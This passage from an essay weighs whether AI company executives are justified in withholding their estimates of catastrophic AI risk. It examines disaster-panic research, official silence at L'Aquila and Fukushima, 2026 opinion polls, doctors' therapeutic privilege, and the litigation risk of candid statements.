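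The option of telling a regulator in confidence also helps to distinguish a sincere excuse from a rationalization. An executive who fears only what the public or her rivals would do with her risk estimate has no reason to hide it from a regulator who can keep it confidential. If she won't tell the regulator even in confidence, the danger of publication can't fully explain her silence.

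## Whether warnings cause mass panic

An executive who would give a regulator her estimate in confidence, but won't give it to the public, must expect the public to handle it badly. The usual prediction is that people would panic. If the head of an AI company said she saw a 15 percent chance of human extinction by 2040, the argument goes, frightened people would hurt themselves and each other, so she protects them by staying silent. Like the bridge engineer's fear for drivers, this concern could outweigh the duty to disclose but wouldn't remove it. The argument succeeds only if panic is likely and would do more harm than silence.

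### What counts as panic

In everyday speech, "panic" can mean anything from a sleepless night to a riot. The sociologist Enrico Quarantelli defined it more narrowly in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954), as acute fear in which a person loses self-control and flees without regard for other people or for whether running makes sense. Researchers have also used the word for people who grab scarce goods with the same loss of self-control and disregard for others. By these definitions, a terrified office worker who walks down the stairs of a burning building and holds the door for the person behind her is not panicking, and neither is someone who reads about AI, sleeps badly and joins a protest outside OpenAI's offices.

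An executive therefore can't count every unwelcome reaction as panic. Voters who hear her estimate of the risk and demand a pause in AI development are doing what informed voters are supposed to do. The pause might be bad policy and would probably cost the executive's company money, but wanting to prevent a pause is a different reason for silence from wanting to prevent panic.

Quarantelli also described the conditions in which panic occurs. People have to believe that they will soon be trapped but can still get out, so miners who know that a cave-in has sealed every exit seldom panic. People who panic also have to believe that they can do nothing about the danger except run, and they tend to feel alone, with nobody to help them.

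### How people behave in fires, crushes and attacks

In the early 1950s, Quarantelli worked on a University of Chicago project that interviewed survivors of tornadoes, explosions and plane crashes. He wanted to study panic but had trouble finding examples. In 1963 he helped found the Disaster Research Center, which sent field teams to hundreds of disasters over the following decades. He still considered panic rare at the end of his career.

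Even during a fire in a crowded building, when a warning seems most likely to cause panic, many people may be slow to leave. On May 28, 1977, about 2,600 people were at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Southgate, Kentucky, some 1,200 of them waiting for a show in its Cabaret Room. According to *The Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire* (Walker, 2021), employees found a fire in an empty function room at about 8:45 p.m. and tried to put it out, and the fire department didn't hear of it for another 10 to 15 minutes. A young busboy then took the microphone in the Cabaret Room and asked everyone to leave. Corbett recounts in *Beverly Hills Supper Club Fire Revisited* that some people left at once, but many stayed in their seats. When the fire burst in, too many people were trying to get out at the same time. The fire killed 165 people, all but two of them within 30 feet of an exit, according to Brickey's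 review of a book about the fire.

Bodies piled near an exit don't necessarily show that people panicked. In *Panic and the Breakdown of Social Order*, Johnson (1987) argues that people who turn selfish in a disaster do so because they have come to see their situation as a contest in which the usual rules no longer hold, not because of irrational panic. He calls this unregulated competition. Even this kind of selfishness was uncommon at the club, where most people queued and looked after the friends and relatives they had come with until the last moments. More of them would probably have lived if they had taken the warning more seriously or received it sooner.

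Johnson also studied the crush that killed 11 people outside a concert by The Who in Cincinnati in December 1979. Newspapers blamed a stampede of fans rushing for good seats. In *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"* (1987), he analyzed interviews with concertgoers and with police who had been on duty, and found no stampede. People caught in the crush were mostly trying to escape it or to help others, while those further back couldn't see that anyone was in trouble. Cocking, a crowd researcher, likewise found that people who fled police charges during riots ran only briefly and tried to pick up anyone who fell.

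People behaved similarly in terrorist attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which investigated the collapse of the World Trade Center, interviewed about 1,000 survivors and estimated that 17,400 people were in the towers when the first plane struck. About 99 percent of those below the floors the planes hit survived. Many delayed leaving to collect their belongings, make phone calls or find out what was happening. Minutes before the second plane struck, an announcement told people in the South Tower that their building was secure and they could return to their offices, and some turned back.

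After the bombings that killed 52 people on London's transport system in July 2005, the psychologist John Drury and colleagues collected survivors' published accounts and interviewed some survivors for *The Nature of Collective Resilience* (2009). Survivors often used the word "panic" for what they had felt, but they described sharing water, bandaging strangers and waiting in the dark for rescue, and they reported very few selfish acts. *Everyone for themselves*, which draws on interviews with 21 survivors of 11 emergencies, suggests that strangers help each other in emergencies because danger makes them think of themselves as one group.

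This evidence has weaknesses. The interviews leave out people who died, and survivors may not admit that they shoved someone aside. Panic also appears rare partly because the definition excludes selfish behavior that was calculated. But the survival rate at the World Trade Center doesn't depend on what survivors say about their own conduct, and survivors of very different disasters give similar accounts. Barr and colleagues (2023), who studied a crush that killed 173 people at a London air-raid shelter in 1943, write that psychologists and disaster researchers have discredited the notions of "panic" and "stampede".

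### Officials who fear panic

Few people panic at warnings, either. In *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (1990), Dennis Mileti and John Sorensen reviewed more than 200 studies of how people respond to warnings. Before people act on a warning, they have to understand it, believe it and decide that it applies to them. At each step they look for confirmation from neighbors, other news sources or what they can see. When people respond badly, they usually do too little. Mileti and Sorensen thought panic was possible only when people are in a confined space, face immediate death and can see that the exits won't let everyone out in time. They advised officials to give the public more information about the danger, including where and when it will strike and what to do about it.

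Yet officials often give less information because they expect panic. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States to argue that people in authority may fear panic in others, cause it, or panic themselves. Other writers have used their term "elite panic" for all of these. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, rumors of murder and looting spread, many of them false. Two days after the storm, fear of lawlessness led Mayor Ray Nagin to order about 1,500 police officers to stop searching for survivors and go after looters.

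An executive who predicts panic has reason to doubt her prediction, because the research shows that people in similar positions have often wrongly predicted it. The research doesn't show that AI executives are making this prediction. Huang comes closest in public when he calls it irresponsible to frighten people, but people can be frightened without panicking.

### Three Mile Island and panic buying

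People sometimes respond to a warning far more strongly than officials intend. On March 30, 1979, two days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Governor Dick Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles of the plant, a few thousand people, to leave. A survey for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission later estimated that 144,000 people living within 15 miles had left. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that the radiation would have a negligible effect on health and that the most serious health effect was short-lived mental stress.

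The evacuation was costly, but it wasn't panic. Families packed their cars and went to stay with friends and relatives. For two days, the plant's owner, the state government and federal regulators had contradicted each other about the danger, and most of the people who left gave the confusing information as one of their reasons. Given what they knew, leaving for a few days was sensible. An executive can still learn from the episode that some listeners will treat a cautious statement as the first hint of something worse, especially if she sounds as though she is holding something back.

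Panic buying is only slightly closer to real panic. When British shops ran out of pasta in March 2020, data from the research firm Kantar showed that only about 3 percent of pasta buyers took home extraordinary amounts. The shelves emptied mainly because millions of households each bought slightly more than usual. Buying an extra packet is reasonable when the neighbors may do the same, even though everyone would be better off if nobody did, and Johnson included a bank run among his cases for a similar reason. A warning can cause this kind of harm without making anyone irrational, but only when something can run out. A forecast of AI catastrophe by 2040 doesn't give people an obvious reason to stock up now.

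### A danger without an exit

The disasters in these studies were mostly sudden, local and visible. Human extinction from AI would be global, might be decades away and may never happen. By Quarantelli's conditions, classic panic is less likely here than in a fire, because people can't flee from a worldwide danger and have no closing escape route to compete for.

Not all of the reassuring findings apply to warnings about AI. The strangers on the London trains helped each other because they were in the same tunnel, but someone reading about extinction may be alone. Most disasters also end within hours or days, whereas a warning about AI has no all-clear, so distress could build up over years. Interviews with fire survivors would never reveal that kind of distress.

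The threat of nuclear war is a closer comparison. Val Peterson, who ran the US civil defense agency, argued in *Collier's* magazine in 1953 that panic could be "the ultimate weapon". During the Cuban missile crisis nine years later, President John F. Kennedy told Americans on television that the Soviet Union was installing missiles that could reach their cities. Some families stockpiled food and a few left town, but most people went to work. This is only one case, and Kennedy's warning came with a government plan to remove the missiles. Still, he described a danger that could have killed millions within days, which is more immediate than anything AI executives have described.

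### L'Aquila and Fukushima

Small tremors shook the area around the Italian city of L'Aquila for months before an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around the city. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, was alarming residents by using radon gas to predict a large earthquake. On March 31, 2009, the national Civil Protection Department brought a group of leading scientists to the city. Around the time of that meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. The earthquake struck six days after the meeting.

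The reasoning about energy was wrong. A swarm of small tremors makes a large earthquake more likely than normal, although the probability usually remains low. De Bernardinis could have said so, and added that anyone in an old building might prefer to sleep elsewhere. Many families in L'Aquila customarily spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. At the trial, relatives testified that some victims had stayed inside on the night of the earthquake because officials had reassured them.

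In 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad protested that the court was punishing the defendants for failing to predict an earthquake. In 2014, an appeals court acquitted the six scientists. It upheld the conviction of De Bernardinis, the official who had told the public not to worry, but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed these rulings in 2015.

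The motive is unusually well documented because police were recording the phone calls of the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, in an unrelated investigation. In one call before the meeting, he described it as a media operation to reassure the public. He seems to have sincerely wanted to calm people whom Giuliani had frightened, and a court later acquitted him too, but he had decided on the message before the scientists met.

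Japanese officials withheld information about a disaster that was already under way. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. The government had a computer system, SPEEDI, to predict where radioactive material would drift. Because of damage at the plant, SPEEDI lacked reliable data on how much was escaping, but it could still estimate the direction. Officials first published one of its maps on March 23. By then, thousands of people from the town of Namie had spent several days sheltering in the Tsushima district, which lay under the plume. Goshi Hosono, an adviser to the prime minister, said in May that officials had feared causing panic. Officials also argued that the projections were too incomplete to be useful.

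Two other decisions more closely resemble an executive keeping quiet about her overall estimate:

- Masataka Shimizu, the president of the plant's owner, TEPCO, told staff not to use the word "meltdown" in public. The company admitted to the meltdowns two months later and to his instruction only in 2016.
- Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, drew up a worst-case scenario for the prime minister in which Tokyo might have had to evacuate. The government kept it secret for months, and officials later explained that they had feared an overreaction.

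Kondo's scenario is the hardest of these cases. If tens of millions of people had tried to leave Tokyo at once, many would probably have died on the way. Evacuation was dangerous even on a smaller scale. Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, many of them among frail and elderly people, while a United Nations scientific committee has found no harm to residents' health that it could attribute directly to radiation. So officials were right that overreacting to a danger can kill more people than the danger does. But most of those evacuees left because the government ordered or advised them to, not because they panicked, and the order often came without transport or medical care for hospital patients.

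In both countries, fear of alarming people was at least part of the real motive, though not always the only one, since TEPCO also had its reputation and liability to protect. The silence harmed people who could have used the information that week, by sleeping in a car or taking a different road out of Namie. Nobody can use an executive's estimate of extinction risk to save themselves so directly. But people who don't hear it lose time to press governments and companies for safeguards, and that loss could matter more if the danger is real.

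### The reaction in the autumn of 2026

Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply partly tested the argument that warnings cause mass panic. Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within days, and Axios called the result an "online panic". Hubinger had given the kind of estimate that some executives decline to give.

People's reactions were mostly undramatic, judging by a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Two parents approached Representative Josh Gottheimer at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. A pastor in Miami answered questions at a Bible study. Readership of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, and Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sold more books in one day than he usually does in a week. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, received several individual donations,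 including one of $40,000. Staff at a company that makes compliance software for medical-device manufacturers decided to review all their risk-management systems. The report uses the word "panic" but describes nobody fleeing, hoarding or attacking anyone.

The closest thing to flight was among people inside the industry. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a BBC interview in which Coxon said that colleagues were quietly making contingency plans and that some had looked at rural property. This account is secondhand, and looking at property is too deliberate to count as panic. Stock prices also fell on September 14, but investors who sell shares because they expect lower profits aren't panicking in Quarantelli's sense.

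While the story was still in the news, Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Politico described the combined 63 percent as the share who say that AI "could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, though the largest of the three groups had chosen only "moderate". In the same poll, 48 percent favored pausing AI development to reduce the risks, and 31 percent wanted it to continue.

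People outside the United States were alarmed too. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, gives Politico's results for six countries. More than half of adults in each country saw at least a moderate risk, and support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 30, 2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

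People were already worried before September, so these figures may not show a surge. In November 2023, 43 percent of 1,989 Americans surveyed were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race (YouGov, 2023). A year later, a survey of 1,110 Americans that used nearly the same words found 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* In an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, cited by SmarterArticles, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Yet when The Argument, an American magazine, polled registered voters in the early summer of 2026, only 27 percent considered extinction from AI likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

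| Date | People surveyed | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1,989 US adults | How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | 43% concerned | YouGov |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | Nearly the same | 36% concerned | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
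| May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | Is human extinction because of AI likely? | 27% likely | Jain |
| September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great is the risk that AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate | Blaze Media |
| September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% concerned | Quinnipiac University |

The questions are too different to show how much opinion moved. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could truthfully say that she is concerned, that the risk is moderate and that extinction is unlikely. She would then count as worried in four of these polls and unworried in the other two. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a forum post about an earlier poll, argues that asking people how concerned they are, "if at all", probably biases the answers. SmarterArticles claims that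 belief in the danger "rose on cue" in September, but the polls it compares asked different things, and its figure from the previous October is already above half.

It is safer to compare answers to a question a pollster has repeated. In March, 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53 percent, so the warnings don't seem to have changed how people see AI in daily life. Fear of extinction may have changed more. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds more worry among liberals in September 2026 than in 2023, but many things other than Coxon's post could have caused the increase over those three years.

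The policies people favored also suggest that they were still using their judgment. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30 percent said they should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 percent said they should slow down. A larger share, 86 percent, supported independent safety standards. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an Associated Press poll, published in October, in which 8 in 10 wanted AI kept under human control.

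If anything, people did surprisingly little. Only 6 percent of the voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all the voters thought it would probably cause human extinction but left it off that list. A February 2026 protest in London, which its organizers called the largest yet about AI safety, drew about 300 people, according to SmarterArticles. Both examples predate Coxon's post, and protests may grow. But the examples suggest that an executive who gives a frank estimate has at least as much reason to expect indifference as panic.

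This was only a partial test of whether warnings cause panic. Hubinger leads a research team, and many people dismissed his figure as marketing. A chief executive who put the risk at 70 percent within three years would be harder to ignore, especially if governments reacted as though she were right. Polls taken within weeks would also miss most slower effects.

### Distress, fatalism and violence

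Silence might still be justified if warnings do serious harm that falls short of panic. Climate change provides some evidence about distress. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries for *Climate anxiety in children and young people*. More than half agreed that "humanity is doomed", and about 45 percent said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. This is a real harm, if the answers are accurate, and warnings about AI could add to it. However, respondents who felt their government was failing or betraying them tended to be more distressed. The survey can't show which caused which, but it gives little support to the idea that young people would feel better if leaders told them less.

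When Amodei called belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, he was warning about fatalism. Research on fear in health campaigns bears on that danger. In *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes and behavior modestly in the intended direction, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do. The researchers found no conditions in which such messages backfired. Most of the studies concerned things an individual can control, such as smoking or getting a vaccine. One person can do much less about superintelligence, so an executive who wants to avoid spreading despair has to point to things people can do together, such as supporting a particular law.

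Violence is the most serious of the three because one person is enough to commit it. *WIRED* reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco offices to stay inside after a threat that the company linked to a former member of Stop AI, a protest group. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is permissible to stop it. Executives have every right to weigh the safety of their staff, and they may know of threats that never made the news.

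But her silence would do little to protect them. Such a person can already find estimates above 10 percent from Hubinger and others, and an executive who won't discuss the danger may seem to confirm that only force will work. How she words her estimate probably matters more. "We're all going to die unless someone stops this" encourages desperate acts. "I think there's about a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction by 2050, so we'll probably survive, and mandatory safety testing would improve the odds" is more informative and gives a frightened listener something lawful to support. She can condemn violence in the same interview and keep her employees' addresses and travel plans secret.

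Some listeners will be badly frightened however an executive words a warning, as some patients are by a grave diagnosis. That is a reason to take care over when and how to speak, for instance by not posting an estimate late at night without an explanation. It would justify silence only if the distress were severe and widespread and better wording couldn't reduce it, and there was no sign of that in the first weeks after Coxon's post.

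## Whether doctors' right to withhold harmful news extends to AI risk

Therapeutic privilege allows doctors to withhold news that would itself harm the patient. It is the most fully developed rule for keeping true information from people for their own good. If AI executives had a similar privilege, an executive could admit that the public has a claim to know her estimate of catastrophic risk and still withhold it to spare people distress. She would still have a duty to disclose, but the privilege would override it.

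### The privilege in law

In 1959, a neurosurgeon named William Spence operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. Spence didn't mention any risk of paralysis, and he told Canterbury's mother that the operation was no more serious than any other. The next day Canterbury fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he couldn't move his legs. He still needed crutches when the case came to trial nine years later. Spence testified that about 1 percent of such operations lead to paralysis. He didn't tell patients this because he thought it might deter them from surgery they needed, or upset them so much that the operation failed.

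The leading American judgment on the privilege is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The court accepted that a doctor may stay silent if a patient would become "so ill or emotionally distraught on disclosure as to foreclose a rational decision", or if the news would hinder treatment or cause psychological damage. But it ruled that a doctor may not stay silent just because the patient might refuse treatment. The court reasoned that allowing this would assume even normal patients can't be trusted to choose for themselves, and that without careful limits the exception "might devour the disclosure rule itself".

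The D.C. Circuit added two safeguards. A doctor who can't safely tell the patient may have to tell a close relative instead, and a doctor who claims the privilege must produce evidence for it, since he is usually the only person who has any. The judges found no evidence that Canterbury was too fragile to hear about the risk, and no reason to keep it from his mother. They ordered a new trial so a jury could decide whether Spence's silence was reasonable.

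British law makes the same distinction. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, gave birth to a son in Scotland in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 percent risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, knew Montgomery was worried about the baby's size but didn't mention this risk. McLellan thought a serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that most women who heard about the problem would ask for a caesarean, which she considered worse for them. The baby's shoulder got stuck, and lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

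The UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that a doctor may withhold a risk if he reasonably believes that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health", but not to prevent the patient from making a choice he considers bad for her. McLellan's prediction that women told of the risk would choose caesareans counted against her, because it showed she knew the risk was likely to affect her patient's decision.

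In *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, Hadskis (2018) proposes narrowing the exception further, so that doctors could use it only as a last resort and only when disclosure is likely to cause substantial and prolonged harm.

### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for US doctors, used to favor withholding bad news but is now stricter than the courts about disclosure. Its 1847 code of ethics gave doctors a "sacred duty" to avoid anything that might discourage a patient. In 2006 the AMA removed an exception that let doctors withhold news that posed an immediate and serious psychological threat. *Withholding Information from Patients*, part of the current code, calls it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in an emergency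 when the patient can't make decisions.

Doctors may still break bad news in stages, but they need a definite plan so that the delay doesn't become permanent. The ethics council's 2006 report, reprinted in the AMA's *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022), rules out delaying disclosure merely to stop a patient from refusing treatment or to give her hope. Under the code, doctors should also ask patients in advance how much they want to know, and respect a genuine wish not to be told.

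### Whether bad news harms patients

The privilege assumes that bad news can sometimes injure a patient. Doctors once believed this happened often enough to justify silence as a general policy. In 1961, Donald Oken surveyed physicians at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, and about 90 percent preferred not to tell patients they had cancer, according to CancerNetwork. The article also recounts one physician's story of a patient who seemed healthy until he learned of his cancer, then lost interest in life, declined rapidly and died.

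Dennis Novack and colleagues later sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital. Of the 264 who replied, 97 percent preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis, according to *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979). *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* collects earlier surveys, which show that the public favored disclosure well before most doctors did. By 1982, almost all Americans wanted to know if they had cancer, according to the health lawyer George Annas.

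| Year | People surveyed | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, 1955 and 1962 | Members of the public | 60–64% said a doctor should tell a patient about cancer | *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* |
| 1953 | 442 Philadelphia physicians | 31% always told patients | *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* |
| 1960 | 5,000 physicians | 16% always told patients | *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* |
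| 1961 | 219 Chicago physicians | About 90% preferred not to tell | CancerNetwork |
| 1977 | 264 staff at a university hospital | 97% preferred to tell | *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* |
| 1982 | US adults | 96% wanted to be told | Annas |

These surveys record doctors' opinions about disclosure, not what happened to the patients. In both 1961 and 1977, doctors said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience, though the two groups had reached opposite conclusions. Better treatments may explain part of the change, since a doctor who can offer better treatment has more reason to explain the disease. But answers to Oken's other questions suggested that the doctors in his survey had decided on emotional and personal grounds. If so, many of them were rationalizing, probably without realizing it.

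Doctors who told patients their diagnosis often still withheld the prognosis. Annas reports that 85 percent of Americans in 1982 wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if their cancer was usually fatal within a year. Only 13 percent of physicians said they would give a "straight statistical prognosis" to a patient with advanced lung cancer. In *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer Near the End of Life*, doctors estimated how long their hospice patients would live and said what they would tell each patient who asked. They would have given their real estimate to only 37 percent of the patients, no estimate to 23 percent, and a different estimate, usually a more hopeful one, to the rest. If Coxon is right about AI executives, they do something similar when they acknowledge the danger publicly but sound more worried in private.

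There is evidence that bad news can do serious harm. Fang Fang and colleagues (2012), in *Suicide and Cardiovascular Death after a Cancer Diagnosis*, compared Swedes recently diagnosed with cancer to people without it. In the first week after diagnosis, the suicide rate was about 12 times as high among the patients, and the rate of death from heart disease and stroke was more than 5 times as high. Both differences shrank quickly, which suggests that the shock of the diagnosis was partly responsible, although the disease and its treatment may have contributed. Suicide was still very rare, with 29 cases that week among more than 500,000 patients.

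Other research found no lasting distress. Andrea Enzinger and colleagues (2015) studied 590 patients with advanced cancer for *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure*. After adjusting for other differences, they found that patients who remembered a doctor telling them how long they might live were no sadder or more anxious than the rest. But fewer than one in five remembered such a conversation, and doctors may have been franker with patients who seemed able to cope. The physician Mack Lipkin defends that kind of selection in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, arguing that a good doctor can usually work out what a patient needs to know and that some patients suffer badly if they hear more. So the evidence supports withholding news from particular patients, but not a general policy of silence.

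### How an AI executive differs from a doctor

A doctor's right to withhold harmful news is hard to extend to an AI executive, partly because she can't assess her listeners one by one. A doctor can notice that a patient is severely depressed and wait until he is better to tell him the diagnosis. An executive who speaks to the public reaches both people who will barely react and people who may be in crisis. To protect those in crisis, she would have to keep her estimate of the risk from everyone, like a doctor refusing to tell any patient about cancer because a few might kill themselves.

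A defender of silence might reply that a rare harm becomes a large one when the audience is big enough. Suppose an executive's estimate reaches 100 million people and drives one in a million of them to suicide, or 100 people in all. Those deaths would be terrible. But about 8 billion people are alive, so the estimate would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

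100 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80 million

Nobody can show that an executive would make AI development even slightly safer by stating her estimate of the risk, and she might increase the risk if she encouraged a race. But if she believes that public pressure could make development even slightly safer, the possible harm to a few listeners is a weak reason to say nothing. She would do better to tell distressed listeners where to get help.

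Doctors also have a relationship with their patients that executives don't have with the public. A doctor has agreed to look after the patient and can share the rest of the news next week. Patients may even agree to let the doctor decide what to tell them. Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues (2004) surveyed registered voters in Tokyo for *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. Among those who wanted immediate and full disclosure of a diagnosis, about 70 percent would still accept their doctor's discretion. A policy of medical discretion might therefore pass Bok's publicity test with many patients. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll suggests that AI executives have much less claim to that kind of trust.

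An executive may also profit from silence, because a frank estimate could lead to regulation that costs her company money. Surgeons can have a similar conflict of interest if they earn more by operating, and the AMA holds that patients have a right to know about their physician's conflicts. Neither the D.C. Circuit nor the UK Supreme Court formally required doctors to be free of conflicts of interest to use the privilege. Still, a financial interest is a good reason to have someone else check the claim that silence protects the listener. The AMA suggests that doctors consult colleagues or an ethics committee before delaying bad news. An executive could consult psychologists with no stake in her company and publish their advice.

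The harm must come from the news itself, and an executive can meet this condition if she fears causing severe distress. She can't meet it if she fears that voters will demand a pause in AI development or that talented engineers will refuse to work for her, because those are choices people would make based on the information, like a patient's choice to have a caesarean. If she thinks a pause would be disastrous, she should explain why, as the UK Supreme Court said McLellan should have explained her preference for a vaginal birth.

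An executive could also tell elected representatives, who are the closest equivalent to Canterbury's mother because voters choose them to make decisions for the whole community. She could give legislators her estimate in confidence, and they could then decide whether to permit the work and how to inform the public. An executive who tells neither the public nor its representatives is in the same position as Spence, who told neither Canterbury nor his mother.

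### Whether people can do anything with the news

Canterbury and Montgomery both had a decision to make, and their doctors withheld information that would have helped. A defender of therapeutic privilege for executives might argue that the public has no such decision. Suppose an executive puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 15 percent. A nurse in Ohio who learns this can't move somewhere safer or opt out of the risk. On this view, the number would only make her miserable, so it is kindest not to tell her.

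Many patients seem to prefer not to hear bad news they can't change. *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, a study from an Islamic cultural context, found that 84 percent of patients thought doctors should tell people they have cancer, but only 36 percent favored telling them about a poor prognosis. Preferences vary widely, however. *Truth Telling and Treatment Strategies in End-of-Life Care* reported a survey in which 98 percent of patients wanted to know even if their illness was terminal, while about 15 percent of the physicians believed that patients in that situation wanted only their families to know, or didn't want to know at all. An executive who assumes that people would rather not hear about AI risk may be making the same mistake as those physicians.

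Even a dying patient can use a prognosis, for example to choose comfort over invasive treatment that won't work. The nurse also has options, though they are less obvious.

One vote almost never decides an election, so the nurse gains little power if only she learns the estimate, though she can also write to her representative or join a campaign. If millions of voters learned it, they could change what politicians do, and Americans elect a new Congress in November 2026. Because voters have to act together, while a patient usually decides for himself, it is more important that the information reaches many of them.

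An engineer with an offer from an AI company can turn it down, or take it and work on safety. Few people face this choice, but it can matter more than most votes. If Marks is right that senior employees are the most concerned, a recruit may accept the job knowing less about the danger than her interviewers.

**Investment** is a weaker option, because no savings plan pays out after human extinction. If the nurse expects to retire in 2050, a 15 percent chance of extinction before then reduces the expected value of her pension by about 15 percent. That might persuade her to save slightly less, but it is a poor reason to empty the account. Someone who has heard only that AI might kill everyone could more easily decide to empty it than someone who has heard a figure.

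The D.C. Circuit held that even a very small chance of death may be significant enough to disclose. The UK Supreme Court added that a risk's importance can't be judged by percentages alone, because it also depends on the benefits and the alternatives. These principles suggest that a 1 percent risk of human extinction is important enough to disclose. But while a patient can refuse surgery on his own, a person can refuse superintelligence only through the kind of informed collective decision Häggström describes.

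An executive also contradicts herself if she says that people can do nothing about AI risk but worries about the policies they would demand. If public pressure could stop AI development, people can act on the news. She could consistently claim that the news would lead people to hurt themselves in their private lives without changing policy, but she would need evidence for both parts.

Some people will prefer not to know, and the law lets patients make that choice. An executive can partly respect this preference by publishing her estimate in a document people can choose to read rather than in a television advertisement. Journalists will repeat the figure, so she can't protect everyone. But staying silent to spare these people would also withhold the information from everyone who wants it.

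## Fear that candid statements will be used in lawsuits

A lawsuit would mainly harm an executive's company, whereas panic and distress would harm the people who hear her estimate of the risk. If she says on a podcast that AI has a 15 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2050, a lawyer for someone injured by one of the company's products could quote her to a jury. The fear is partly justified, since plaintiffs already quote AI executives' warnings. It is less clear how much the quotations affect the cases, or whether staying silent would protect the company.

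### How a public statement becomes evidence

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. American courts generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the speaker. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statements don't count as hearsay when its opponent offers them, since a company can't reasonably object that it had no chance to question its own chief executive. Lawyers call such statements party admissions, even when the speaker hasn't admitted anything.

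The rule, in Indiana University's copy of the text, also covers statements by employees "on a matter within the scope of that relationship and while it existed". The treatise chapter *§ 32.09 Agent Admissions* gives the example of a truck driver, whose remarks about his own accident can be used against his employer, but not his remarks about an SEC investigation. An interview about AI risk is well within a chief executive's job. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent might also be used against Anthropic, since he leads its alignment research. Coxon's posts probably couldn't be if he had already left the company when he wrote them. But he could testify about what executives told him in private, and their words could be party admissions.

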